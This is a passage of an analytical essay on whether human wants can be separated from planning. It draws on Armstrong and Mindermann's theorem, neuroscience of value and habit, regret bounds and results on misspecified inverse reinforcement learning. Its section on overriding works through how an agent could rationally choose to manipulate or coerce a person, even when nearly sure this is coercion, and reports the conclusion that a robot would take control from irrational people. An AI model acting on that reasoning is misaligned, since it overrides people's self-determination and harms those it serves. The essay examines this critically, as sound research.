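In the world of three situations, suppose the woman says that she wants to leave the cake everywhere. If we assume that people describe their wants correctly nine times in ten, and that their errors are spread evenly over the other seven reward functions, the probability that she wants this rises from 1/8 to 9/10. If we assume that they are right only half the time, it rises to 1/2. In both cases, the result is the reliability we assumed. We can check a weather forecaster's reliability against the weather, but we have no separate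 record of the woman's wants to compare with what she says.

Still, some useful assumptions about testimony take very little information to specify. On the reversed reading, the woman wants to be ill and does the opposite of what would achieve it, so her statement that she wants to be healthy is false. We can exclude this reading by assuming that what people say about their wants is true more often than false. This assumption takes about one bit, a single yes-or-no choice. Armstrong thinks two bits would exclude all three of the standard degenerate pairs, though not the many similar pairs.

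Deciding which statements to believe is harder. At breakfast the woman says she wants to lose weight, and at the party she says she has earned a slice. Assuming that people usually tell the truth doesn't help us choose between the two. We could give more weight to what she says when calm than to what she says when tempted, but this builds the doctor's view of her into the evidence.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers whether a few assumptions of this kind might be enough to make the rest usable. Suppose people label some examples for an algorithm, such as by calling a case of anchoring a bias. In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm learns roughly what a preference is and can then treat psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about preferences, so a small set of labels gives it access to an enormous amount of testimony. In the pessimistic scenario,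 the algorithm reads a psychology paper and learns only that someone wrote it. It misclassifies new cases as soon as they differ from the labelled ones, and each additional set of labels helps only a little.

He doesn't say which scenario is more likely. He worries about the second because biases may have little in common with one another. For instance, he thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. If so, an algorithm that groups cases by their form might put anchoring with a love of chocolate. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct this, because the labels wouldn't determine which grouping people meant.

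A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their underlying wants should be the same in both, so a difference should come from bias. For example, people tend to be less patient in their choices than in the preferences they state. Martin expected this second source of evidence to reduce the number of labels needed, but not to remove the need for them.

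Approval has its own distortions. The woman may approve of leaving the cake because she wants to be healthy, or because she is ashamed to admit how much she enjoys it. Kokotajlo's donor approves of effective charities but gives to conspicuous ones, and on the simpler account of him, his approval is the misleading part. When someone's actions and approval conflict, at least one of them is a poor guide to what the person wants, but we need a further assumption to know which.

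### Whether physicists need assumptions like these

The commenter who appealed to testimony thought it distinguished this problem from physics, where we have no testimony that the laws are empty and all the complexity is in the initial conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference was important. If we are willing to believe some of what people say, testimony may even make it easier to separate their planner from their reward than to separate the universe's laws from its initial conditions.

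However, physicists also rely on something like testimony when they read their instruments. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, you already need to know the temperature, and early thermometer makers had no independent way to measure it. Nineteenth-century physicists made progress by comparing many thermometers and preferring the kinds that agreed with one another. They assumed, without being able to prove it, that a good instrument gives the same reading whenever the temperature is the same, and this led them to discard instruments that had seemed sound.

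An observer can treat the woman's statements in a similar way. If she tells her husband one thing and her doctor another, at least one of the statements is unreliable. If what she says at breakfast matches what she tells her friends and what she pays to avoid, the observer has some reason to trust it. He could also use known goals here, by giving people goals in a game, asking them afterwards what they had been trying to do, and counting how often they were right.

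The comparison fails when the observer has to choose between accounts that agree about everything the woman says and does. A physicist who trusts a bad thermometer will eventually make a wrong prediction, such as expecting water to freeze when it doesn't. But an observer who believes what she says at the party over what she says at breakfast can explain the breakfast remarks as politeness or guilt, and keep predicting both correctly for the rest of her life.

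## Whether the brain keeps wanting and planning apart

Two accounts of the woman on the diet can match in everything she says and does but differ on what goes on in her head. In one, she weighs how much she wants the cake against how much she wants to be healthy. In the other, she takes the plate out of habit, as she has at a hundred parties, without weighing anything. Theorem 1 covers only her behaviour, so one of these accounts could still be right about her brain. If one part of the brain registers how much people want things and another works out how to get them, the split is a fact about how people are built.

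The commenter who would have been astonished to find a reward in people's heads was predicting that the brain does not keep wanting and planning apart, but cited no brain research. Armstrong made a similar prediction about his simple scanner, which looks for a part that assigns numbers and a part that acts on them. He expected it to find no such parts in a human brain. Neuroscientists have evidence that bears on both predictions, but they disagree about how to interpret it.

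### What Alice's program adds

Looking inside an agent can reveal what its behaviour doesn't, as with Alice, the poker player in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, and she calls under either of two possible programs. Under one, she judges her chances by the cards and wants Bob's money, and under the other, she judges them by his confidence and wants his affection.

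In this example, though, we don't need the code to tell the two programs apart. If Alice gets a two and a three in the next hand, and Bob is just as confident, the first program folds and the second calls again. Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that we could tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she already knew Bob's cards. They add that we make a huge number of normative assumptions whenever we read people this way, including that Alice isn't trying to please Bob and failing every time.

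To test whether code can reveal something that behaviour cannot, we need two programs that always act alike. Suppose a third version of Alice works out from the cards how likely she is to lose, and calls when the chance is below one half. Except in exact ties, it plays every hand as the first version does. By Theorem 1, we could still say that this Alice wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. But a reader of the code could look for a part that gives losing a high score and another part that reverses the scores. If neither is there, the reversed account describes machinery that Alice doesn't have, and we have a reason to reject it that we couldn't have got from her behaviour alone.

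Separating wanting from planning depends on knowing what the parts do. If someone replaced every name in the first program with a random string, a reader could recover some of the meanings by experiment. After dealing thousands of hands, the reader might find that one number is high when Alice usually goes on to win and low when she usually loses, and conclude that it estimates Alice's chance of winning. It is harder to find out by experiment whether a number represents something Alice wants, because she might keep track of the time just as accurately whether or not she cared how late it was.

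### Who puts the labels on

Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, including its parts and which feed into which. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box knowledge about each other. When someone freezes on stage, we know that she is afraid, although we know nothing about the circuits involved.

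None of these levels determines the next. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks simplicity deals with this problem well but doesn't help to decide which parts to label beliefs and which preferences. Suppose two boxes in a diagram receive observations and pass their results to a third, which picks the action. Either of the first two could be the beliefs, and the other the preferences. An observer could also reduce both to passing information along and put everything else in the action selector. This is the indifferent planner in diagram form, and it takes even less description because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

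To tell beliefs from preferences, Armstrong would add assumptions about what each is like, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption correctly separates the woman's opinion about whether the bakery is open from her sweet tooth. It works less well for hunger, which can come and go within an hour.

A commenter wondered whether the labels belong to the agent at all. Perhaps a robot's code contains the quantities a, b, c and d, and its preferences are some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers ever calculate. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, but thought this interpretation might turn out to be a natural one after some work on the definition. Preferences could still be a fact about the robot, just as a class has an average age even if nobody is exactly that age or has worked it out. The stronger objection is that onlookers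 could use many different functions to calculate the robot's preferences, whereas everyone calculates an average in the same way.

Another commenter used hockey to give a reason to expect some functions to work better than others. When teams change ends for the second period, a description that separates a team's aims from its skills only needs a change to which goal the team is attacking, while one that combines them has to describe all the players' movements again. Armstrong doubted that the division giving the shortest description would also identify preferences, but he then allowed that it might and thought the question was worth investigating empirically.

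### Changing what a rat wants

Psychologists had already tried something similar with animals, changing only how much an animal wanted something and watching whether its behaviour adjusted. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) gave rats two kinds of food pellet, one earned by pressing a lever and the other free. They then taught each rat to avoid one kind by making it ill after it ate that kind. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed it less than those that had learned to avoid the free ones.

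Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because pressing led to nothing. They must have combined their knowledge of how to get the pellet, by pressing the lever, with their knowledge that the pellet was now disgusting and so not worth getting. The rats stored the two separately enough that the experimenters could change one without changing the other.

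A record of the woman's meals lacks this kind of evidence, because nobody has deliberately changed what she wants. But Theorem 1 still applies to the experiment. A rat's policy includes what it does after being ill, so an indifferent planner can reproduce the result. We have to assume that the illness changed what the rat wanted. This assumption is attractive for the same reason as the hockey commenter's description, since a single change in the rat would explain changes in everything it does to get that food.

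Longer training gave a different result. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After he had put them off the pellets, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed much as before. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation in instrumental learning* (2004), Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept rats goal-directed even after long training. So the two kinds of behaviour depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

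A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing it regardless of how much it values the food. The indifferent planner is close to literally true of this rat's lever pressing, though it is absurd as an account of a whole person. If the woman eats her late slice at home out of the same kind of habit, that tells us little about what she wants now.

We can't be sure that people form habits in the same way. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. But in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits: Five failures in experimental habit induction*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried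 five times to produce habits by long training and failed each time. A few days in a laboratory may not be enough, since everyday habits take years to build up.

### Neurons that follow value

The devaluation experiments suggest that rats have information about what food is worth to them, but don't show where in the brain that information is or what form it takes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for it in single brain cells in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006). They offered monkeys a choice between different amounts of two juices. The colour of squares on a screen showed the juice, the number of squares showed the amount, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes. If a monkey offered one drop of juice A or four drops of juice B chose each about equally often, the researchers concluded that a drop of A was worth four times as much to it as a drop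 of B.

The researchers recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices offered, and others tracked the value of whichever offer the monkey chose. A neuron of the second kind would respond the same way to one drop of A and four drops of B if the monkey valued them equally. Very few responses depended on which side an offer appeared on or which way the eyes moved. This looks a lot like a reward function separate from the part of the brain that carries out the action.

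However, the researchers had to infer the values from the monkeys' choices, by assuming that a monkey picks what it values more. They then found neurons whose firing matched those values. The match shows that something in the brain corresponds to the values, but it can't confirm the assumption used to calculate them. Someone who prefers the double negative can still say that the neurons register how much the monkey dislikes each juice, and that it goes after what it dislikes. Firing rates don't rule this out, because some of these neurons fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly. We have to assume, without evidence from the recordings, that a signal that leads an animal to approach something registers attraction. This assumption is very reasonable and takes about one bit to specify.

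A signal can also accompany a choice without contributing to it. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* by passing electric current through the same region while monkeys considered their offers. Weak currents raised the value the monkeys seemed to place on offers and biased their choices as the researchers had predicted. Stronger currents made their choices more erratic.

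Results from rats complicate this. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Matthew Gardner and colleagues (2017) switched off the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex while rats chose between foods, and the choices hardly changed. In a 2020 study, they found that rats did need this part when first choosing between a new pair of options. Perhaps animals work out what things are worth when a choice is new, and later rely on something more like a habit.

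The best-known signal of this kind involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to communicate with others. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that dopamine neurons report the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected. If V is the amount of reward the animal expects from a given moment on, the *prediction error* is

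δ = r + γV(after) − V(before),

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is a discount factor. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and, to keep things simple, γ is also 1:

| Event | r | V(before) | V(after) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A light comes on that always precedes juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The juice arrives after the light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
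| The juice fails to arrive after the light | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved this way. They fired in a burst when the monkeys got unexpected juice, and after training they fired in response to the light instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, they briefly stopped firing when it was due. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in rats that this signal can cause learning. They added a second cue to one that already predicted sugar. Rats normally learn little about the second cue because they already expect the sugar. When the researchers activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about it.

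The r in the formula is the closest thing neuroscience has to the reward that the commenter didn't expect to find. If the theory is right, something in the brain scores what happens, and the scores shape what the animal does later. But the animal doesn't have to be trying to get high scores. A dog that learned to walk to heel for biscuits may keep doing it for years after the biscuits stop. Similarly, the scores could explain how the woman came to want cake, even if she doesn't want the scores themselves.

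The brain may also have more than one set of scores. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates, and that a neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another. If the woman's brain is similar, it contains several estimates of what a slice of cake is worth, some of which discount the future more steeply than others. An observer would still have to decide whether the steeply discounted estimates express part of what she wants or are part of how she fails to get it. Kokotajlo's guess that better theories of the brain would have many components instead of two looks right so far.

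### Choosing without a score

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally calculates economic value at all. They argue against the idea that an animal chooses by scoring juice, sleep and company on a single scale and comparing the scores. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value in experiments. But many other things also vary with value, such as how closely an animal attends to an offer, and a neuron that tracks one of them will seem to track value. People can also choose by rules of thumb that need no overall score. A shopper might take the cheapest jam, for example, and consider flavour only if two jars cost the same.

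Their main alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Daniel Bennett, Niv and Angela Langdon (2021) set out models of this kind in *Value-free reinforcement learning*. In a simple version, the woman has one number for eating cake and another for eating fruit, and the difference between them determines how likely she is to choose each. If both start at 0, she is equally likely to choose either. Suppose she then eats cake and enjoys it. With a modest learning rate, the number for cake rises to 0.05 and the number for fruit falls to −0.05, so she is about 52.5 per cent likely to choose cake next time.

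These numbers measure only how strongly she favors one food over the other. They could be the same for someone who loves both foods and someone who can barely stand either. A researcher who recorded them during a choice might easily mistake them for how much she values each food.

The model removes values from the choice, but it still learns from reward, so it needs a signal that she enjoyed the cake. *Habits without values* (Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, 2019) removes reward from habit learning too. In its model, repeating an action strengthens the habit whether or not the action turned out well. Suppose a habit's strength starts at 0 and each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After twenty evenings of cake, the woman's habit has a strength of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, even if she regretted every slice. The model also has a goal-directed part that uses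 values and competes with habits for control.

Recent experiments support parts of this picture. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman (2023) report that dopamine seemed to set how fast mice adjusted their behaviour as they learned that a sound predicted water. They also report that changing the dopamine had effects that the usual theory of learned values doesn't predict. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) describe a second kind of dopamine signal in mice that had to go left or right depending on a sound. They report that this signal reflected how unexpected the movement was and strengthened whatever the mice kept doing, which is close to what Miller and colleagues had proposed. But they also found that it could not teach the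 mice which action earned a reward. For that, the mice still needed the ordinary prediction error.

The rats that stopped pressing for disgusting pellets are a problem for theories that do without values entirely. If the rats had learned only how strongly to favour pressing the lever, they would have kept pressing until experience at the lever taught them otherwise, so they must have had some information about the food itself. Hayden and Niv can accept this, since a rat can avoid those pellets without a scale that also covers sleep and company. The stimulation experiment is harder for them to explain. But the monkeys in it were choosing between juices, after long practice at a task designed to make them compare amounts, so it doesn't show that a person deciding between cake and a longer life puts both on one scale.

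So the commenter's prediction was too strong if it meant that nothing in the brain represents what things are worth, but it may well be right if it meant that people have no single reward that all their actions serve.

### Wanting without liking

Suppose a neuroscientist found a group of cells in the woman's brain that fire whenever she sees cake, and showed that she takes a slice when they fire strongly and leaves it when they don't. This would be good evidence against the account that she acts from habit alone. But research on addiction gives a strong reason not to conclude that she wants the cake after all and that her talk of health is a pretence.

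Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", how strongly something attracts an animal, from "liking", how much the animal enjoys it. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson used a toxin to destroy rats' dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating, but they licked their lips as much as healthy rats when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

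Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) produced the opposite pattern in *Intra-accumbens amphetamine increases the conditioned incentive salience of sucrose reward*. They injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats. The rats then worked much harder for sugar when a cue for it appeared, but they showed no sign in their facial expressions that they enjoyed it more.

Something similar can happen in people. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) let men who had been addicted to heroin press a lever to earn injections, and asked them how each injection felt. The men worked for a dose of morphine so low that they couldn't tell its effects from those of a placebo, but they didn't keep working for the placebo. So they weren't working for a pleasure they could report.

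Berridge and Robinson also distinguish this "wanting" from wanting in the ordinary sense, in which someone has a goal in mind and expects to be glad to reach it. The cake may therefore attract the woman strongly, give her little pleasure, and be something she thinks she would be better off without. A scan that measured all three would give the observer three candidates for her reward function. Eating the cake is a success if he picks the attraction, but if he picks the pleasure or her own judgement, it is a mistake, and the attraction belongs in the planner with her other failings. To choose among them, he needs a view about what it is to want something, though he can ask the question without assuming the perfectly rational inner agent that Infante and colleagues reject.

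Doctors already face this choice with some Parkinson's patients. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and many patients take drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, surveyed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of patients taking such a drug and 6.9 per cent of those who weren't. The survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

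A patient who starts to gamble while taking the drug is much like Armstrong's button-pressing machine after someone has pressed its switch. The drug may have given him a new desire, released an old one, or made him act against what he wants. We know far more about him than about an arbitrary machine, including which chemical changed and roughly where it acts. Most doctors would say that the drug is making him act against his wishes, and would probably point out that he never gambled before, that gambling is ruining him, and that he is relieved when it stops. These are good reasons to lower the dose, but none of them comes from measuring his dopamine.

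## What the answer changes for inferring what people want

Whether the split is a fact may matter for some purposes and not for others. A doctor who lowers a patient's dose because the patient has started to gamble is making a judgement about what the patient wants, but a casino that only forecasts the patient's bets doesn't have to make one. Kokotajlo leans towards agreeing with Armstrong that the split isn't a natural fact, but thinks this makes no difference to their argument about simplicity.

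He is right about that argument. Whether the shortest program for the woman's policy contains the intended pair doesn't depend on which view of the split is correct. But suppose the Occam sufficiency hypothesis is true and someone finds that program. A friend who now has the intended pair must still decide whether to act on it. If there is a fact about what the woman wants, and short programs tend to describe such facts correctly, the friend has learned something about her. If there is no such fact, he has learned only that one description of her is shorter than the others, and he needs a reason to use length to decide whether to bring cake. He could say that people would judge this pair reasonable, but then he is relying on their judgement rather than on simplicity.

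### Predicting her and helping her

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is a reply to one of Armstrong's plans for learning human values. A comment under it separates three tasks for a machine that has learned from a large set of people's answers to moral questions. The first is to predict their answers to more questions of the same kind. The second is to predict their answers in situations unlike any in the set, like asking a program that was taught to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary to write 33. The third is to give better answers than the people did, as a program can learn a video game from human players and then beat them.

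The baker who stocks cake for the woman on the diet has the easiest task, because he can use any compatible pair. All of them produce her policy, including the one in which she wants nothing.

Predicting what she will do in new conditions is harder because a real observer has seen only part of her policy. Suppose he has watched her leave the cake at the bakery and eat it at a party, but has never seen her at home. If he thinks she wants to be healthy and gives in when a host is watching, he will predict that she leaves the cake at home. If he thinks she gives in when she is tired, he will predict that she eats it. A split helps him guess here, and he can find out which guess was better by spending one evening at her house. But he can't learn from that evening whether to reverse both halves of the better account, since the reversed pair makes the same predictions everywhere.

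Some tests of what people want also come too late. In another comment's example, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to keep her present organs working may behave alike today, and would behave differently only when someone offered to turn them into cyborgs.

A friend who wants to do better for the woman than she does for herself has to separate the reward function from the rest of its pair and act on it alone. If he uses the greedy pair, he can't improve on what she does, because she already gets everything she wants. If he uses the intended pair, he might keep cake out of the house. If he uses the negative of the intended pair, he would try to make her ill.

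One participant in the discussion thought that good questions could help a machine move from the second task to the third. The machine would find every reasonable way to extend what it had learned, invent cases where those extensions disagreed, and ask people about them. This could work for health and organs, because the woman can say how she feels about becoming a cyborg. But asking her questions can't help the machine choose between compatible pairs, because they all predict the same answers from her.

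Someone can exploit her without making the split. A shop that knows she buys cake when she is tired can advertise to her at ten in the evening without knowing why she buys it. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarises a paper with Rebecca Gorman that compares recommendation systems with different amounts of information about people's values, biases and policies. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can then exploit people without giving them anything of value. They therefore want systems to learn values directly, instead of learning the biases first and working back from behaviour. That requires somebody to have labelled the values as values, and so to have made the split already.

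### How badly a helper can do

*Regret* measures how much reward a helper loses by following one policy instead of the best one. If V_R(h) is the total reward that a helper's policy h can expect by the reward function R, then

Reg(h, R) = max_h′ V_R(h′) − V_R(h).

Armstrong and Mindermann take a result about regret from Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have by any reward function:

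max_R Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ max_{h′, R} Reg(h′, R).

Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and let M be that gap. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best. The amount by which h falls short of the best policy under R and the amount by which it falls short under −R therefore add up to M, so at least one of them must be M/2 or more.

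Suppose a friend decides whether the woman has cake on three occasions, at the bakery, at the party and at home. Each occasion is worth 1 if she gets what she wants and −1 if she doesn't.

| What the friend arranges | Regret if she wants cake everywhere | Regret if she wants none anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cake three times | 0 | 6 |
| Cake twice | 2 | 4 |
| Cake once | 4 | 2 |
| No cake | 6 | 0 |
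| A coin toss each time | 3 on average | 3 on average |

Every row adds up to 6, so no plan can bring both columns below 3. The only plan that keeps both at 3 ignores her. Letting her act as usual doesn't avoid this either, because she eats cake on two of the three occasions, which puts her in the second row.

The theorem is about the worst case. If the friend is 99 per cent sure that she wants to be healthy and 1 per cent sure that she wants the opposite, arranging no cake leaves her only 0.06 worse off on average. He is probably justified in being that confident, but his confidence didn't come from watching her. The economist's rule and the doctor's rule from earlier select these two reward functions, so someone who can't decide between the rules is in the position the table describes.

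Regret also counts failing to help the same as doing harm. A friend who leaves the woman alone may have a regret of 4, but she would have lost those 4 points without him, so many people would consider him less responsible than a friend who talked her into the cake.

### A satisfied wish or coercion

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same formalism to an agent that can change how a person behaves. The agent chooses once, at the start, whether to leave her alone or override her. If it overrides her, she pursues with perfect skill whatever goal the agent has picked. The methods they have in mind range from manipulative advertisements to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

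To keep the example simple, they assume that the person is fully rational when left alone. So imagine that the woman wants to be healthy and has no trouble refusing cake, until an agent overrides her and she eats it at every opportunity. Her policy covers both conditions, and three accounts fit it:

| How she plans | What she wants | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally throughout | Health before, cake afterwards | It changed her wants, and she now gets what she wants |
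| Her wants stop guiding her after the override | Health before, cake afterwards | It took control of her, and happens to make her do what she now wants |
| Her wants stop guiding her after the override | Health throughout | It forces her to act against her wishes |

The remaining combination, in which she is rational and wants health throughout, wrongly predicts that she will go on refusing cake.

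They define overriding in terms of regret: an agent overrides a reward function when it puts someone in a situation where her own behaviour scores badly on that reward function. The woman now does very badly by the third account, but by the first she does as well as possible and the agent has overridden nothing. The definition is clear, but we can't use it to decide whether this is coercion until we have chosen a pair.

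An agent can even have a reason to override someone when it is nearly certain that the result is coercion. Suppose it gives a 99 per cent chance to her original wants and 1 per cent to the view that an override really changes them. Over a thousand actions, her original wants give her a point for eight hard-won achievements and nothing for the rest, so leaving her alone is worth 8. The agent could instead make her pursue something very easy, such as sitting still. That would be worth 1,000 by the changed wants and, let us say, 0 by the original ones. The average is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10, so the agent overrides her. (I have invented the figures, but the reasoning is theirs.)

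If a person isn't fully rational, an agent can turn her into someone who perfectly pursues the reward function it attributes to her. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from an irrational person. They say their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. One could try to add these by giving a low score to anything she does after the agent overrides her, since a situation can include its own history. But her behaviour fits the reward function equally well with or without this penalty, so whoever adds it has to justify it on other grounds.

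### Choosing assumptions and answering for them

If the split is a fact, a friend who brings cake to a woman who wants to be healthy has made a mistake, and the right kind of data could correct him. Besides records of her meals, he would need separate evidence of how she pursues her goals, such as what she does when he already knows her goal, or which parts of her brain guide her choices. Until he had that evidence, his assumptions would be provisional.

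If the split is a convention, he can't settle the choice by measurement, but he can still give reasons for it. He could say that the woman preferred one account of herself after hearing both, or that an empty cupboard is easier to put right than a heart attack. People defend organ donation policies with reasons of this sort, and others can challenge his in the same way. He could also avoid most of the decision by acting only where her choices never conflict, as Bernheim and Rangel's ranking allows, but then he would throw out stale rolls and never touch the cake.

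People can still make mistakes when applying a convention. If a hospital adopts the doctor's rule, its staff can misapply it, for example by counting a choice as calm when the patient was in pain. More evidence would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't show that the hospital should have adopted the economist's rule.

How much someone has to choose depends on how broadly each assumption applies. Armstrong's two bits are enough to exclude the standard degenerate pairs. Assuming that the woman wants some things more than others excludes the pair with zero reward. Assuming also that she neither always does what she most wants nor always does what she least wants excludes the greedy pair and its double negative. But the patchwork that is indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings can satisfy both assumptions.

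In the world of three situations, 16,777,216 planner-reward pairs were compatible with her policy. Excluding the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners removes only ten of these, and the rest are still spread almost evenly over the eight reward functions. Under a simplicity prior the ten would matter much more, but if they were excluded, similar pairs would then take their place.

In this small world, Armstrong is right that excluding every bad pair amounts to defining the proper one by hand. Three well-chosen yes-or-no answers single out one of the eight reward functions, and writing a reward function down also takes three answers. In a larger world, one assumption can replace most of the answers. With a thousand situations and two actions in each, there are 2^1000 reward functions of this kind. Assuming that she wants the same thing everywhere reduces them to two, and one more answer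 decides between them. So nobody has to write out her wants situation by situation, which fits Armstrong's later argument that normative assumptions can be short. But the assumption may well be wrong, since she might want cake on her birthday even if she doesn't on other days. Her friends also disagree about the remaining question, whether she wants the cake.

### When the model is slightly wrong

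Nobody's model of how people choose is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward function. In their setup, a person's true planner turns her true reward function into a policy. An observer sees the policy, assumes a slightly different planner, and finds a reward function that would have led that planner to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate then measure the distance between the two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where their rankings are exact opposites.

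For the models in common use, they prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a value they describe as very large. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the situation.

The bakery shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer thinks the woman's discount factor is 0.96, adds 1,000 to the reward of everything she does in the bakery, and subtracts 960 from any action that takes her there. As before, the two changes cancel in his model, so the altered reward function still fits her behaviour. But if her discount factor is really 0.95, the 1,000 is worth only 950 when she sets out, and each visit carries a net penalty of 10. If a slice of cake is worth 1, an assistant that uses the altered reward function with her true discount factor will keep her away from the bakery even when she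 wants cake.

A sensible observer wouldn't pick such large numbers when small ones fit equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid the problem, but point out that the restricted set must still include the true one.

They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Someone who takes cake on 50.1 per cent of evenings behaves almost exactly like someone who takes it on 49.9 per cent. But under the usual noisy choice rule, the first person slightly prefers taking cake and the second slightly prefers leaving it, so their reward functions are exact opposites, apart from the units. This case is less alarming than it sounds because both preferences are weak.

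Skalse and Abate had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that some errors are harmless, including any error, however large, about how noisy a person's choices are. If an observer thinks the woman is twice as noisy as she is, he doubles every difference in value that he infers from her choices but keeps them in the right order.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more hopeful. It shows that, under assumptions its authors consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. They report that tests with simulated and human data support their theory. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single reward function to fit the data best, which is rarely the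 case, and that it uses a poor measure of the distance between reward functions. If we subtract the numbers, a reward function that scores cake at 0.01 is very close to one that scores it at −0.01, but maximising them leads to opposite behaviour.

The two papers answer different questions, because we can infer little about the usual case from the worst one. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, an observer who wrongly assumed that every walker was rational apart from noise still recovered about 80 per cent of the available reward on average. That loss is serious, but much less harmful than working against the walkers. The theorems do show that predicting real people well does not guarantee a similar result for them.

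All of these results assume that the person has a true reward function, which the observer can get wrong. On Armstrong's view she doesn't, but the mathematics still applies to two observers who adopt almost the same convention. If one treats the woman's discount factor as 0.95 and the other as 0.96, they may attribute very different wants to her, and neither could say the other's figure was wrong. That makes the convention harder to defend, since few people would want such a small difference in the discount factor to matter so much.

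### Teaching people to fit the model

An observer whose model doesn't fit people can improve the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of things a system has done, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their comparisons. To do this, the algorithm has to assume some rule by which people compare.

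The researchers taught people a simple game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, each move loses one or two, and each coin earns one. The researchers therefore knew the reward function people were supposed to use. They then showed people pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and asked which was better.

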